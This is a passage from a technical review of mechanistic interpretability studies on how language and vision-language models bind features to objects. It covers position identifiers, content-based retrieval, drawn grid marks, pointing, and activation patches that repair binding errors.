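These swaps used passages with 20 groups and nine open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. All nine models did two tasks, and two of the smaller ones did all ten. When the swapped position was at the beginning or end of the list, it almost entirely determined the answer. In the middle, the models gave the exact positional answer only about 20% of the time. Their other answers were mostly lexical or reflexive, or were items from groups near the positional one.

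Models relied mainly on reflexive retrieval when the answer was the first word in its group and on lexical retrieval when it was the last, as the direction of attention would suggest. They used both when the answer was in between.

At the layer Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched to get the reflexive result, the swapped vector seems to hold a pointer to the answer. They tested the simpler explanation, that the vector already held "pie" as the finished answer, by changing the counterfactual passage so that Ann loves cod, which the original passage doesn't mention. A finished answer would have made the model say "cod". The model did so when they patched one layer later, but not at the layer they had used, where the pointer seems to have had nothing to point to.

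The blur comes mainly from the number of groups rather than the length of the passage. Padding shorter lists with filler sentences to match the length of a 20-group passage changed the results only slightly. With 10,000 tokens of padding, however, the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and lexical retrieval also weakened.

### How the signals combine

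Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised these results in a formula that gives every group *i* a score, which a softmax then turns into a probability:

score(*i*) = *w*ₚ · N(*i*; *i*ₚ, σ²) + *w*ₗ · [*i* = *i*ₗ] + *w*ᵣ · [*i* = *i*ᵣ]

The positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to groups *i*ₚ, *i*ₗ and *i*ᵣ, respectively. The positional term is a bell curve N whose width σ depends on the place in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 for the group named in it and 0 for every other group. The weights *w* come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour.

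In an example with invented numbers, the question is about the tenth of 20 groups, and the positional curve has a height of 2 and a standard deviation of three groups. With the positional term alone, the right group gets about 13% of the probability and each of its two neighbours gets 12%. If the lexical term adds 4 to the right group, its share rises to about 89%. A small amount of content information can therefore make up for an imprecise position, if it matches only one group.

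On held-out data from Gemma-2-2B on a task about musicians, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 means identical. A formula that put all the probability on the positional group scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 from spreading the probability equally across all groups. These scores are averages over 150 swaps for each combination of places, so they describe the model's typical behaviour better than its answer to any one question.

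The score of 0.44 understates how useful position is, because a prediction that puts all its weight on one group earns little credit when the model answers with a neighbouring group. When a bell curve spread the weight over nearby groups, position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which word of the group the question asked for. The lexical and reflexive terms without position scored 0.67 or 0.68. Position therefore still carries much of the information in long lists, but it only narrows the answer to nearby groups, and content picks out one of them.

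The mix also depends on how a model encodes position. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) ran the same kind of swap on 22 text models and 29 tasks. In each of the 13 models that apply rotary encoding the same way in every layer, positional answers were the most common of the three kinds. In each of the other nine, which vary the encoding between layers, lexical or reflexive answers were the most common. Positional answers made up 65% of the three kinds combined in Qwen2.5-72B but only 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

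To test whether the encoding was the cause, they compared small models that other researchers had trained with the same settings except for the encoding and how far back each layer could look. Limiting the range of some layers made little difference by itself. Also removing rotary encoding from the remaining layers reduced the ratio of positional to content-based answers from 0.30 to 0.14. In these models, linear probes were less accurate at identifying an item's place in the list (83% instead of 95%), but their accuracy for the word paired with it was about 99% in both groups.

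Content-based retrieval has trouble telling similar candidates apart. Enouen and Galhotra hid four keys of four words each in a long text and asked models for the value stored under one of them. When the keys had no words in common, the models with rotary encoding throughout scored 97% and those with the reduced encoding scored 88%. When the keys shared two words, the scores fell to 85% and 57%. If vision-language models retrieve colours by content, they should have similar trouble with objects that look alike.

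### What training on images changes

The rotary encoding influences the mix, and the training data may too. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) investigates why vision-language models can outperform the text-only models they are built on at retrieving information from long texts. The researchers trained small 12-layer transformers from scratch on a task similar to the Shapes task of Saravanan and colleagues.

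Each prompt lists coloured shapes, pairs each shape with an item, and then asks which item goes with a given colour. For example, a prompt might list a red triangle and a blue circle, then pair the triangle with item 7 and the circle with item 4. The answer for red is item 7. In the image version, a picture of the coloured shapes replaces the first list, and the rest stays in text.

The text-only models trained on prompts with up to eight pairs and learned to answer these perfectly. The researchers then tested how well different kinds of training prepared a model for longer text lists:

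| Training | Average accuracy on longer lists |
|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% |
| Text, then text with filler tokens between the pairs | 57.5% |
| Images, then text again | 69.5% |
| Images, then text again, then filler tokens | 83.6% |

Interchange interventions showed a change of strategy. The text-only models relied on position, while the image-trained ones relied on content, even after they had returned to text. Attention knockouts, which block one token from reading another and measure how much accuracy falls, helped the researchers trace how each strategy works. They describe three circuits, which would handle the example as follows:

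1. In the positional circuit, "red" in the question finds "red" in the first list and copies the place of that pair. Separately, "triangle" in the second list finds "triangle" in the first list and copies the place too, and item 7 takes it from there. The answer position then looks for the item with the matching place.
2. In the colour-key circuit, "triangle" in the first list takes in the colour red from the word beside it. The triangle in the second list retrieves "red" from there and passes it to item 7, so the answer position can look for the item marked red.
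3. In the shape-key circuit, "triangle" in the first list takes in the colour red as before. The question's "red" then looks back for the shape marked red and copies "triangle", and the answer position looks for the item marked triangle.

In both content-based circuits, the colour becomes readable by probes from the activations on the shape word, which the researchers call a binding signature. In the positional circuit, the activations on the shape word never encode the colour, and the model never represents "red triangle" as a unit. All the text-only runs showed the positional pattern, and all the image-trained runs showed one of the content-based patterns. Which content-based pattern appeared varied with the random starting weights and the vision encoder.

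The researchers suggest that translation invariance caused the change. In text, the pairs appear at regular positions in a sequence, so a model can learn to match positions. In an image, a red triangle can be anywhere, and its location doesn't help identify the answer. The summary of the conference version claims only that image training disrupts the positional shortcut "in part" for this reason.

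The weaker claim seems right, because an arbitrary location can still be a useful temporary label. The triangle and its colour share a location wherever the triangle is, which is how position identifiers are supposed to work. The researchers also shuffled the order of the pairs in the text, so a pair's place was arbitrary there too. Another possible cause is the vision encoder, whose patch vectors can already combine colour with shape, whereas a text model has to join two separate words. Training on images where the objects always occupy the same places would help to tell these causes apart, since the change should then be weaker if translation invariance is responsible.

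The image-trained models also had training that the text-only models lacked. They started from the text model that had already seen filler tokens, and they practised naming the shape that goes with a colour or the colour that goes with a shape. This task rewards joining colours to shapes, which is the first step in both content-based circuits. A text-only model with the same practice and amount of training would be the fairest comparison.

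### How far this extends to large models

For large pretrained models, the researchers compared three generations of Qwen vision-language models with their text-only counterparts, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used the swaps of Gur-Arieh and colleagues and computed the ratio of content-based to positional effects:

| Generation | Text-only model | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
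| Qwen 2.5 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.82 | 2.46 |

The vision-language model has the higher ratio in all three generations, but the difference is small in two of them. The ratio is also above 1 in the text-only models, so they already relied more on content than on position before image training. The table gives one ratio per model with no estimate of uncertainty, and the models in each pair may differ in more than their exposure to images.

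The evidence that these models use a content-based circuit comes from probes, because tracing the circuits with knockouts would have taken too much compute at this size. Colours were easier to read from the activations on shape words in the vision-language models than in the text-only ones, and they became readable in the order that the colour-key circuit predicts. But a probe can't show that the model uses the colour for retrieval, and a language model could carry information from an adjective to the noun beside it for many other reasons. A better test would be to change only the colour information on a shape word and check whether the answer changes to match.

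Both comparisons used text prompts. They suggest that training on images can affect how a model binds words, but they don't show how the same model binds the parts of a picture.

### Two meanings of "symbolic"

Papers use the word "symbolic" for different mechanisms. *Seeing to Generalize* uses it for the content-dependent retrieval that Gur-Arieh and colleagues call lexical, while Assouel and colleagues use it for position identifiers, which are independent of content. A study that reports "symbolic binding" may therefore be evidence for binding by either content or position.

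Both uses have some logic. A symbol can be a particular token, such as the word "red", that a system compares with other tokens. It can also be a variable, like *x* in algebra, that stands for whatever someone assigns to it. Here is what each would mean for a model that has to find a red square:

| Work | What "symbolic" refers to | What the model would search for |
|---|---|---|
| *Seeing to Generalize* | Matching by colour, shape or name | "Red" or "square" |
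| Assouel and colleagues | Labels that are independent of content | The label for the object's place |

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, follow the second use and include binding identifiers in it. They trained small networks to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB with arbitrary tokens. To measure how much a network relied on abstract roles, they replaced the average activation for role A with the one for role B and counted how often the answer switched to match the other rule.

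Networks trained with a vocabulary of 50 tokens never switched, while those with 500 or more almost always did. When every token always had the same role in training, the switching rate fell from 98% to almost zero, because the networks could learn which tokens were A's and which were B's. The same effects appeared in modified transformers and in simpler networks without attention. In a second task, in which the networks had to bind entities to attributes, the variety of the data again determined whether they developed binding identifiers.

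This need not contradict the image-training study. Varied data produced content-independent labels in one case and content-based binding in the other, but the two tasks had different shortcuts. Memorising tokens worked on Li and Webb's patterns until the tokens changed roles, whereas matching places worked on the lists of coloured shapes until the list grew longer. A model may learn whichever kind of binding works reliably on its training data. Photographs vary in both content and position, so they don't obviously favour either kind.

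### Mixtures on image tokens

No published study seems to have tested for this mixture of mechanisms on image tokens. Most of the experiments that support position identifiers could not have detected it. In the scene description task, for example, the prompt gives the model nothing to look up by content.

The last-token experiment by Cui and colleagues has a different limitation. In their published example, the two images have no colours in common, so a lexical signal for "grey" or a reflexive pointer to "black" would have no match in the clean image. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the words that the content signals pointed to, their model fell back on position alone. The rank phase would therefore appear even in a model that normally uses a mixture. One of the models Cui and colleagues tested, Gemma-3-4B, also belongs to a group that Enouen and Galhotra found to retrieve mostly by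 content from text. The target was also always at one end of the row, where the positional signal in text is sharpest.

The key swap in the June 2025 study by Assouel and colleagues is better evidence against retrieval by content alone. The model could have searched for the named shape directly, but it usually followed the swapped labels, so the position part of the keys must have outweighed any trace of the shape. However, no object in a two-by-two grid is surrounded by others, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to objects in the middle of a crowded scene.

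The design of Gur-Arieh and colleagues would be straightforward to adapt to images. Suppose the clean image shows a red square, a green circle, a blue triangle and a yellow star in a row, and the question is about the star. The counterfactual image has a blue square in second place, and the question is about the square. After a swap at the last token position, the answer "green" would indicate positional retrieval, "red" lexical retrieval, "blue" reflexive retrieval and "yellow" no effect. As with the cod, a counterfactual colour that is missing from the clean image would distinguish a pointer from a finished answer. Repeating the test with up to 20 objects would show whether the mix of retrieval types changes for objects in the middle.

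If position identifiers on image tokens behave like those in text, a model should make the most errors on objects in the middle of a crowded row, and should mostly confuse them with their neighbours. Adding objects should increase errors more than spreading the same objects over a larger image. However, identifiers in text may become less precise in the middle of a long list because the model has to keep track of order, whereas each image token can get its coordinates directly from the vision encoder. Identifiers that encode coordinates might therefore stay precise in the middle of a row even if identifiers that encode rank do not.

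A three-by-three grid would help to separate these cases. If the identifier is a rank in reading order, the model should easily confuse the last object in the top row with the first object in the middle row, because they are third and fourth despite being on opposite sides of the image. It should also confuse the central object with the objects to its left and right more often than with those above and below, which are three ranks away. If the identifier records place in two dimensions, the model should confuse the central object with all four neighbours. Content would reduce both kinds of error when every object is distinct, so the pattern should be clearest when the objects share colours and shapes.

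## Identifiers created by drawn lines, labels and pointing

If position identifiers work as proposed, a model uses an object's position as an index for finding its features. A user can make such an index visible by drawing lines and labels on the image, or have the model write it out by asking for each object's coordinates. Both methods reduce errors on several tasks, though they may not work through the model's own identifiers.

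### Three lines and one instruction

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, drew three evenly spaced horizontal lines across each image and numbered the resulting rows from 1 to 4. They also added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to scan the image in order, following the lines. The method needs no training and only one query per image.

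They tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on four tasks. In visual search, the model had to say whether an image of 20 to 50 objects contained a target, such as a green L among red Ls and green Ts. The other tasks were counting 10 to 20 objects, listing the colour and shape of every object, and choosing the right spatial relation from four options.

The search score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on images with and without the target, so a model that always answers "no" scores zero. The description score is an edit distance that adds one point for an object with one wrong feature, two for a missed object and none for an invented one. The table shows average scores on flat synthetic images, before and after adding the lines and the instruction.

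| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual search (harmonic mean) | 0.48 → 0.73 | 0.34 → 0.66 | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.30 → 0.40 |
| Counting (% correct) | 12.0 → 38.8 | 8.5 → 10.7 | 6.3 → 19.1 | 5.8 → 40.8 |
| Description (edit distance, lower is better) | 1.94 → 1.62 | 3.01 → 2.20 | 3.65 → 4.39 | 8.12 → 7.39 |
| Spatial relations (% correct) | 43.0 → 52.5 | 34.2 → 36.3 | 29.5 → 27.5 | 48.5 → 50.0 |

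Results on photographs were more mixed. GPT-4o improved from 69% to 77% on spatial relations, for example, while Qwen2.5-VL fell from 80% to 77%.

Qwen's large gain in counting may not all come from better perception. With the lines, it was right on 45%, 59% and 77% of images with 12, 16 and 20 objects, but on only 13% and 10% of those with 14 and 18. Guessing the same number for each of the four rows would produce this pattern, because the total would always be divisible by four. This explains at most part of the results, since Qwen was also right on 41% of images with ten objects.

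Izadi and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with different marks on the images. Without the row numbers, the search score hardly changed (0.70 instead of 0.73), but counting accuracy fell from 31.6% to 19.1%, close to the 16.9% for unmarked images. Search therefore seems to benefit from the lines alone, whereas counting needs labelled rows. Vertical lines gave the best search score (0.76) but didn't help with counting.

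GPT-4o described scenes less accurately when the prompt told it to divide an unmarked image into four horizontal sections than when the image contained the lines. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt also helped less than the lines on all four tasks.

Izadi and colleagues suggest that the lines let the model process fewer objects at a time, which reduces interference between similar objects. This explanation doesn't require an identifier. Their attention maps for Qwen2.5-VL show that the model attends more strongly to the matching row as it writes each row's count, but the researchers did not edit any activations. The study shows that visible marks often help, but it doesn't establish how they help.

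### Grounding identifiers

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Grounding IDs*, looked for an internal cause. They kept the three lines, replaced the row numbers with the symbols &, #, $ and @, and put the same symbols in the prompt. They propose that the model then forms a grounding identifier (grounding ID), a label shared by the image tokens in a marked row and the words the model writes about that row.

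They first measured how closely the words and the image tokens match, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B and images of 15 different objects, each the size of one image token. They matched each phrase the model wrote, such as "red circle", to the object it named, then compared the two in two ways:

- **Attention.** For each word, they took the highest attention weight that any head gave to each image token, and averaged these by row. The result is a four-by-four table of written rows against image rows. A strong diagonal means that the words about a row mostly read from that row.
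- **Similarity.** At each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between an object's image token and the words for that object.

With the marks, the diagonal was stronger and similarity in the last layers was higher. Both measures covered only objects that the model had named correctly. The prompt also made the model begin each line with the row's symbol, so the words and image tokens could have become more similar just because both contained traces of that symbol.

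Their activation swap is better evidence. Each image had four rows, with one symbol and one object per row, and the order of the symbols varied at random. Suppose a source image has a green square in row @. Hasani and colleagues took the activations of the square's tokens at every layer and put them in row & of another image. They also put the activations of the object in the source's row & into row @ of that image. The swap included one token of padding around each object but none of the symbols' tokens. They then asked the model for the shape or colour of the object in row @.

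Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the green square in 98% of cases, even though the square was now next to the &. In the other 2%, it named the object that had come from row &, as a model that relied on what was next to the @ would. The swap also worked, though less consistently, in InternVL3.5-8B (75% success for shape and 82% for colour) and Qwen2.5-VL-3B (93% for shape and 73% for colour). Guessing would give 25% for shape and 12.5% for colour.

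An ordinary position identifier can't explain the 98%. The square's tokens probably also carried its position in the source image, but the symbols were in random order, so that position matched the location of the @ in the second image only about a quarter of the time.

In a stricter version, the second image contained the symbols +, ×, % and !, but the question was still about a symbol that appeared only in the source image, such as &. Hasani and colleagues kept only the trials in which the model had correctly answered "none" before the swap. After the swap, the model named the object from that symbol's row in the source image in 86% of these trials. The object's tokens must therefore carry information about the symbol itself.

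Unlike the binding identifiers in text, a grounding identifier depends on one of the two things the model has to bind, the symbol, though it doesn't seem to depend on the object's colour or shape. The closest parallel is Feng and Steinhardt's film-review task, in which the activations on an option stored its letter. Hasani and colleagues likewise compare their result to lexical binding. They also found that the average difference between two symbols' activations pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference between the activations of objects in the corresponding rows. They do not report adding such a difference to an object's tokens, which would test whether the label can move without the object.

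The experiment also doesn't show where the label comes from. The vision encoder might spread traces of the symbol along its row, or the backbone might copy them there. Swapping the activations only at the projector's output would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Fewer invented objects

Hasani and colleagues then tested whether the marks reduce errors in descriptions. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on synthetic images with 20 objects. Precision is the share of listed objects that are in the image, and recall is the share of the image's objects that the model lists.

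| Where the symbols and row structure appear | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Prompt only | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Image only | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Prompt and image | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Each cue alone improved precision, but using both improved it much more, as expected if the symbol works as an address shared by the text and the image.

Some of the errors on unmarked images may have little to do with binding. In an example from Hasani and colleagues, the model wrote "blue circle" five times. It seems to have lost track of which objects it had already listed, and writing the list row by row would make that less likely.

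The type of mark also matters. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.21 for unmarked images. It rose to 0.29 with symbols on individual objects, 0.44 with a box around each object, and 0.62 with a symbol for each row and lines between the rows. Marking individual objects should have worked best if the marks helped mainly by giving each object its own label. The results therefore suggest that much of the benefit comes from dividing the scene into parts and setting an order for reading them.

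For photographs from COCO, they drew a grid instead of rows. The share of captions that mentioned at least one object not in the image fell from 32.4% to 27.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 29.2% to 23.2% for GPT-4o and from 44.2% to 37.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attention to the image also stayed higher as the captions got longer. InternVL3.5-8B made such errors in fewer captions, but the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image rose from 6.1% to 8.1%.

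The grid lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present by about four percentage points on all three sets of questions. This was mostly because the model missed more objects, including some that crossed the grid lines. None of these tests on photographs measures binding errors, because they check whether an object is present, not whether the caption gives it the right attributes.

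### Pointing in words

Molmo, a family of open models, can count objects by pointing, which means writing the coordinates of each object in turn before giving the total. Haputhanthri and colleagues compared the centre of Molmo-7B's attention on the image with the coordinates it was writing as it counted this way, and found that the two matched most closely at layer 19. The model's training had rewarded correct coordinates but had not directly supervised where it attended.

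To test whether this attention affects the output, they replaced the attention pattern for one point with the pattern for another. This made the model more likely to write the other point's coordinates. The effect peaked at layer 19, in a small group of heads they call search heads. They found similar heads in Qwen2.5-VL, where blocking a few of them from reading the image greatly reduced accuracy, while blocking random heads did not.

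The replacements also suggest that the model keeps a record of the furthest object it has reached. When Haputhanthri and colleagues gave an early point the attention pattern of a later one, the model continued from the later object and skipped those in between. When they gave a later point an earlier pattern, the model did not start again from the earlier object.

They then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 search images of 50 letters each. One learned to give only the final answer. The other learned to point, writing each object's coordinates, then its shape and colour, before giving the answer. Each training image contained at most one target, and the test images used new combinations of colour and letter. Both versions were nearly perfect with one target. More targets should make the task easier, but only the pointing version stayed accurate with up to 50.

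The pattern was the same for counting. After training on images with up to 10 objects, the pointing version still counted well on images with 11 to 15, while the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% for larger counts. Pointing also generalised better on photographs, but both versions had trouble there even with object counts they had seen in training.

The counting comparison favours pointing for reasons that have little to do with binding. The direct version never had to give an answer above 10 during fine-tuning. The pointing version numbers its coordinates as it writes them (x1, x2 and so on), so it has already written the total by the end of the list.

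Two variants help separate the effect of numbering from that of pointing. In one, the model wrote dots instead of coordinates but kept the numbers and descriptions. In the other, it described each object before giving its coordinates. Both did worse than the standard format, so neither the numbering nor the presence of coordinates explains the whole benefit. Coordinates seem to help most when they come before the description, as one would expect if the model uses them to find the object's features.

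Pointing also reduced attention to distractors (objects other than the target) and increased attention to the target. Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors, but their main scores cover only final answers, and they do not report how often the written descriptions gave an object another object's colour or shape.

A model can also point without writing coordinates. *Visual Marking as a Native Reasoning Capability for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to predict where the objects are and to add its own map of dots to the input. Each entry in the map shares a grid location with one of the image tokens, so the model receives the map in the same format as the image.

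### A stronger index or a new one

These studies suggest that marks and pointing could help either by strengthening an index the model already has or by giving it a new one that it can refer to in text.

There is good evidence that models have some index even without marks. Hasani and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL's attention moves from top to bottom and left to right as it describes an unmarked image, and that marks sharpen this pattern. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL attends to objects one at a time even before training, though less precisely, and that it is very bad at counting by pointing.

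Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, provide causal evidence that Qwen3-VL-8B tracks its place in an image as it writes a list. Their images show a row of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and the model has to list the letters in every panel that contains a given shape, such as a heart. Its output contains only the letters, not coordinates. At the comma after each letter, the model stores what they call a cursor, the place in the image that its list has reached. When they replaced this state with the one from another run, the model continued the list from the other run's place in about 98% of cases.

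The panels divide the image into parts, and the letters appear in both the image and the answer, much like the symbols in the grounding experiments. Gandikota and colleagues report that the mechanism also works for photographs, so it is less likely to depend on this layout.

A model can't pass its progress directly from one answer to the next, because information that one token computes at a given layer can only reach later tokens at higher layers. A record updated with each answer would soon run out of layers, so the model has to reconstruct its progress from the answers it has already written. Written coordinates could make this easier, because later tokens can read them from the first layer on. If so, pointing mostly strengthens an existing process by writing its intermediate results into the text. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

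The swap with different symbols shows that drawn labels can also supply something new, since a model can't have a label for "row &" until it sees the symbol. The drawing could still strengthen the position signal too. A stronger position signal can help without any drawing, since Cui and colleagues corrected some errors by amplifying position information in the activations. The lines may improve the position identifiers, while the symbols make it possible to refer to each row in the question.

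None of these studies measured position identifiers in the same images with and without marks. A researcher could do so by repeating the grounding swap and asking about the same scene by symbol ("the object in row @") and by place ("the object in the second row from the top"). If the object's tokens carry both a symbol label and a position label, the answer to each question should depend on the matching label, and the two answers could be different objects. Repeating the question about place on images without lines or symbols would show whether the marks make the position label more reliable.

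## Whether failed identifiers explain binding errors

Assouel and colleagues conclude that failures of position identifiers are responsible for binding errors. Their argument has three premises:

1. Models make more errors when the objects in an image share features.
2. In the same images, the models' activations represent the objects' positions less distinctly.
3. Replacing these weak identifiers with ones from easier images makes the models more accurate.

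Similar objects could cause both the errors and the indistinct identifiers, so the conclusion depends mostly on the third premise.

### Errors when objects share features

Evidence that shared features cause errors is older than the work on identifiers. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* described tests of four commercial models, since replaced by newer ones (GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5). In a visual search task, the models had to determine whether an image contained a target among 4 to 50 other objects. They were always right when the target was a green circle among red circles, regardless of the number of circles. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and accuracy fell substantially as the number grew.

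A model can find the green circle by checking whether anything in the image is green. This doesn't work for the green L, because red, green, L and T all appear among the other letters. The model has to know which colour goes with which letter. People who have to answer quickly show a similar difference between the two tasks.

The same study varied feature entropy (how distinct the objects in an image are) in a counting task with 1 to 20 objects. Accuracy was high up to about five objects and then dropped sharply. It was highest when every object had its own colour and shape, lowest when all the objects were identical, and in between when they shared only a colour or only a shape. The result suggests that similar objects interfere with each other, but it isn't evidence of binding errors. If every object is a red square, giving one square the colour of another changes nothing, so the model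 can only lose track of which squares it has counted.

A third task, describing scenes with 8 to 15 objects, is closer to binding. The researchers counted the feature triplets in each image, which are sets of three objects where one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. The models made more errors in images with more triplets. However, the errors included every difference between the model's list and the true one, so missed objects counted as well as wrong combinations.

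Assouel and colleagues tested feature entropy in the scene description task, in which the model names the one object that the prompt leaves out. Their low-entropy images contained every combination of two colours and two shapes in a two-by-two grid, or of three colours and three shapes in a three-by-three grid. In the high-entropy images, every object had its own colour and shape. By the 2024 definition, the low-entropy images contain 4 feature triplets in the smaller grid and 36 in the larger one, and the high-entropy images contain none. For each grid size, the low- and high-entropy images have the same number of objects in the same places and differ only in the objects' features.

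The difference in accuracy was large. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right in 90% of the high-entropy trials and 51% of the low-entropy ones. Identifiers may not explain all of this gap, because a model can solve the high-entropy trials by elimination.

The low-entropy images also make it hard to tell what kind of error a model has made. Suppose the prompt leaves out the blue circle and the model answers "red circle". The model may have found the blue circle and given it the red square's colour, which is a binding error, or it may have described the red circle a second time. Since every combination is in the image, any answer using the image's colours and shapes describes an object that is there. The accuracy figures therefore combine binding errors with failures to keep track of the list.

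### Less distinct positions

Assouel and colleagues again used representational similarity analysis to compare the identifiers. The activations matched the objects' positions less well in low-entropy images, both at the words for the objects already named and at the last token, where the model should represent the position of the missing object.

Shared features could plausibly have this effect because the ID retrieval heads find an object's place by matching its description to the image tokens. In an example with invented numbers, each of four objects has one image token, and a token scores 2 for each feature it shares with the description "red square". If the objects are all distinct, the red square scores 4, the others score 0, and the red square gets 95% of the attention. If the image contains all four combinations of red, blue, square and circle, the red circle and the blue square each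 score 2. The red square's share falls to 78%, and these two objects get about 10% each. The head then copies back a label that blends three places. With nine objects that combine three colours and three shapes, the red square's share falls to 62%, compared with 87% for nine distinct objects.

In this account, the identifiers fail because the model uses content to find them. The remedy would be better matching between words and image tokens, not necessarily better identifiers. Assouel and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that it was unclear why the identifiers degrade in low-entropy scenes. The revised version of their paper attributes the failures to interference during ID retrieval.

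The similarity analysis may also exaggerate the degradation, because it compares the activations with the missing object's true place. When the model selects the wrong object, even a perfectly clear label for that object's place would lower the match. Suppose a model's label at the last token is always clear, but in 30% of trials it stands for one of the three wrong objects in a two-by-two grid, each equally likely. The correlation with the true places would fall from 1 to 0.36, which is (0.7 − 0.1)², because each comparison involves two trials. Assouel and colleagues don't report excluding the trials that the models got wrong, so the weaker match could reflect blurred labels, wrong choices or both.

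### The repair

In the revised version, Assouel and colleagues averaged the outputs of a model's ID selection heads for each grid position, using the high-entropy trials the model answered correctly. They then ran the low-entropy trials, replacing the outputs of the same heads with the average for the missing object's position. The last column below is the gain in accuracy divided by the difference between the high-entropy and low-entropy scores.

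| Model | High entropy | Low entropy | Low entropy, repaired | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

Accuracy rose in all four models, so the output of these heads affects whether a model names the right object. But at least half of the gap remained in each model, and nearly all of it remained in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

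The June version reported a similar repair in Qwen2-VL-7B that closed about half of the gap. With nine objects, accuracy was 99% in high-entropy images and 89% in low-entropy ones, and the repair raised the latter to 94%. With sixteen objects, these figures were 79%, 59% and 70%. This repair replaced the whole residual stream at the last token in layer 18, whereas the later repairs replaced only the outputs of selected heads. Replacing the whole stream removes more of the model's own label, so less of it remains to interfere with the new one. This may explain why the June repair closed more of the gap than most of the later ones, although the models also differ.

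Assouel and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5-7B improved least because its high-entropy identifiers were also imprecise, given its score of 70.3% on high-entropy images. The other results give little support to this explanation. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored only about five points higher on those images, yet the repair closed nearly three times as much of its gap. The two Qwen models had almost the same high-entropy score, but the repair closed 50% of the gap in one and 29% in the other. The averages also came only from trials that the model got right, which should have excluded many imprecise identifiers.

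The remaining gap could have several causes. The edit may have been incomplete, because heads outside the selected group could still pass on the old label. The feature retrieval heads may have received the right label and still fetched features from similar objects. If elimination raises the high-entropy score, even perfect identifiers would not close the whole gap.

### What the patch supplies

The researchers have to know where the missing object is to choose the right average, so the patch also gives the model part of the answer. It would help a model whose own identifier was degraded, one that had a clear identifier for the wrong object, or one that had made no choice at all. The improvement shows that many low-entropy errors arise before or while the model selects a place, but not that the identifiers themselves had degraded.

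Assouel and colleagues report no control patch for this experiment. One useful control would insert an average from low-entropy trials that the model answered correctly. If this helped as much as the high-entropy average, the benefit would come from supplying the place and not from a cleaner label. Inserting the average for a wrong place would test whether the patch carries a place. If it does, the model should name the object there.

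The table also shows only the net change. A gain of 11 points could mean that the patch corrected 11% of the trials and broke none, or that it corrected 20% and broke 9%. Reporting corrected and broken trials separately would show how disruptive the edit is. Applying the patch to the high-entropy trials that a model gets wrong would test whether supplying the place also helps where features don't overlap.

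### Strengthening position in photographs

In their amplification experiment, Cui and colleagues added the directions learned by their position probes to every image token of COCO photographs. This avoids one of these problems, because they didn't have to know where the objects were. The task also comes close to testing binding, with place as the attribute, since a model that puts a dog to the right of a newspaper when the dog is on the left has assigned the dog the newspaper's side.

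The table shows the share of failures corrected in two models, for left-right and above-below questions combined. The advantage over random directions shrinks under stricter ways of choosing the strength, as it does for left-right questions alone. The Gemma figures in the last row come from a slightly smaller set of photographs.

| How the strength was chosen | Gemma-3-4B: probe directions | Gemma-3-4B: random directions | Qwen2-VL-2B: probe directions | Qwen2-VL-2B: random directions |
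|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each photograph | 40.2% | 9.6% | 54.5% | 13.1% |
| Best single strength for all failures | 26.8% | 7.7% | 42.6% | 13.1% |
| Chosen on some failures, tested on others | 24% (15 of 62) | 11% (7 of 62) | 35% (18 of 52) | 17% (9 of 52) |

The probe directions still corrected about twice as many held-out failures as random directions did, so they probably have a real effect, though the samples were small.

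Strengthening the position directions can correct a model's failures, but it can also turn right answers into wrong ones. When Cui and colleagues applied this edit at a single strength to all 440 questions, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.9%. The edit corrected 36.9% of its failures and made 6.4% of its right answers wrong. For Gemma, the edit mostly changed which questions the model got right. It corrected 22.6% of Gemma's failures (about 47 questions) but made 18.5% of its right answers wrong (about 43 questions), so accuracy hardly changed, from 52.7% to 53.6%.

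At the same strength, accuracy on seven general tests of visual question answering fell by at most five points. Halving the strength limited every loss to two points and preserved about three-quarters of the benefit. At a strength of 13, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell by 16 points on one test.

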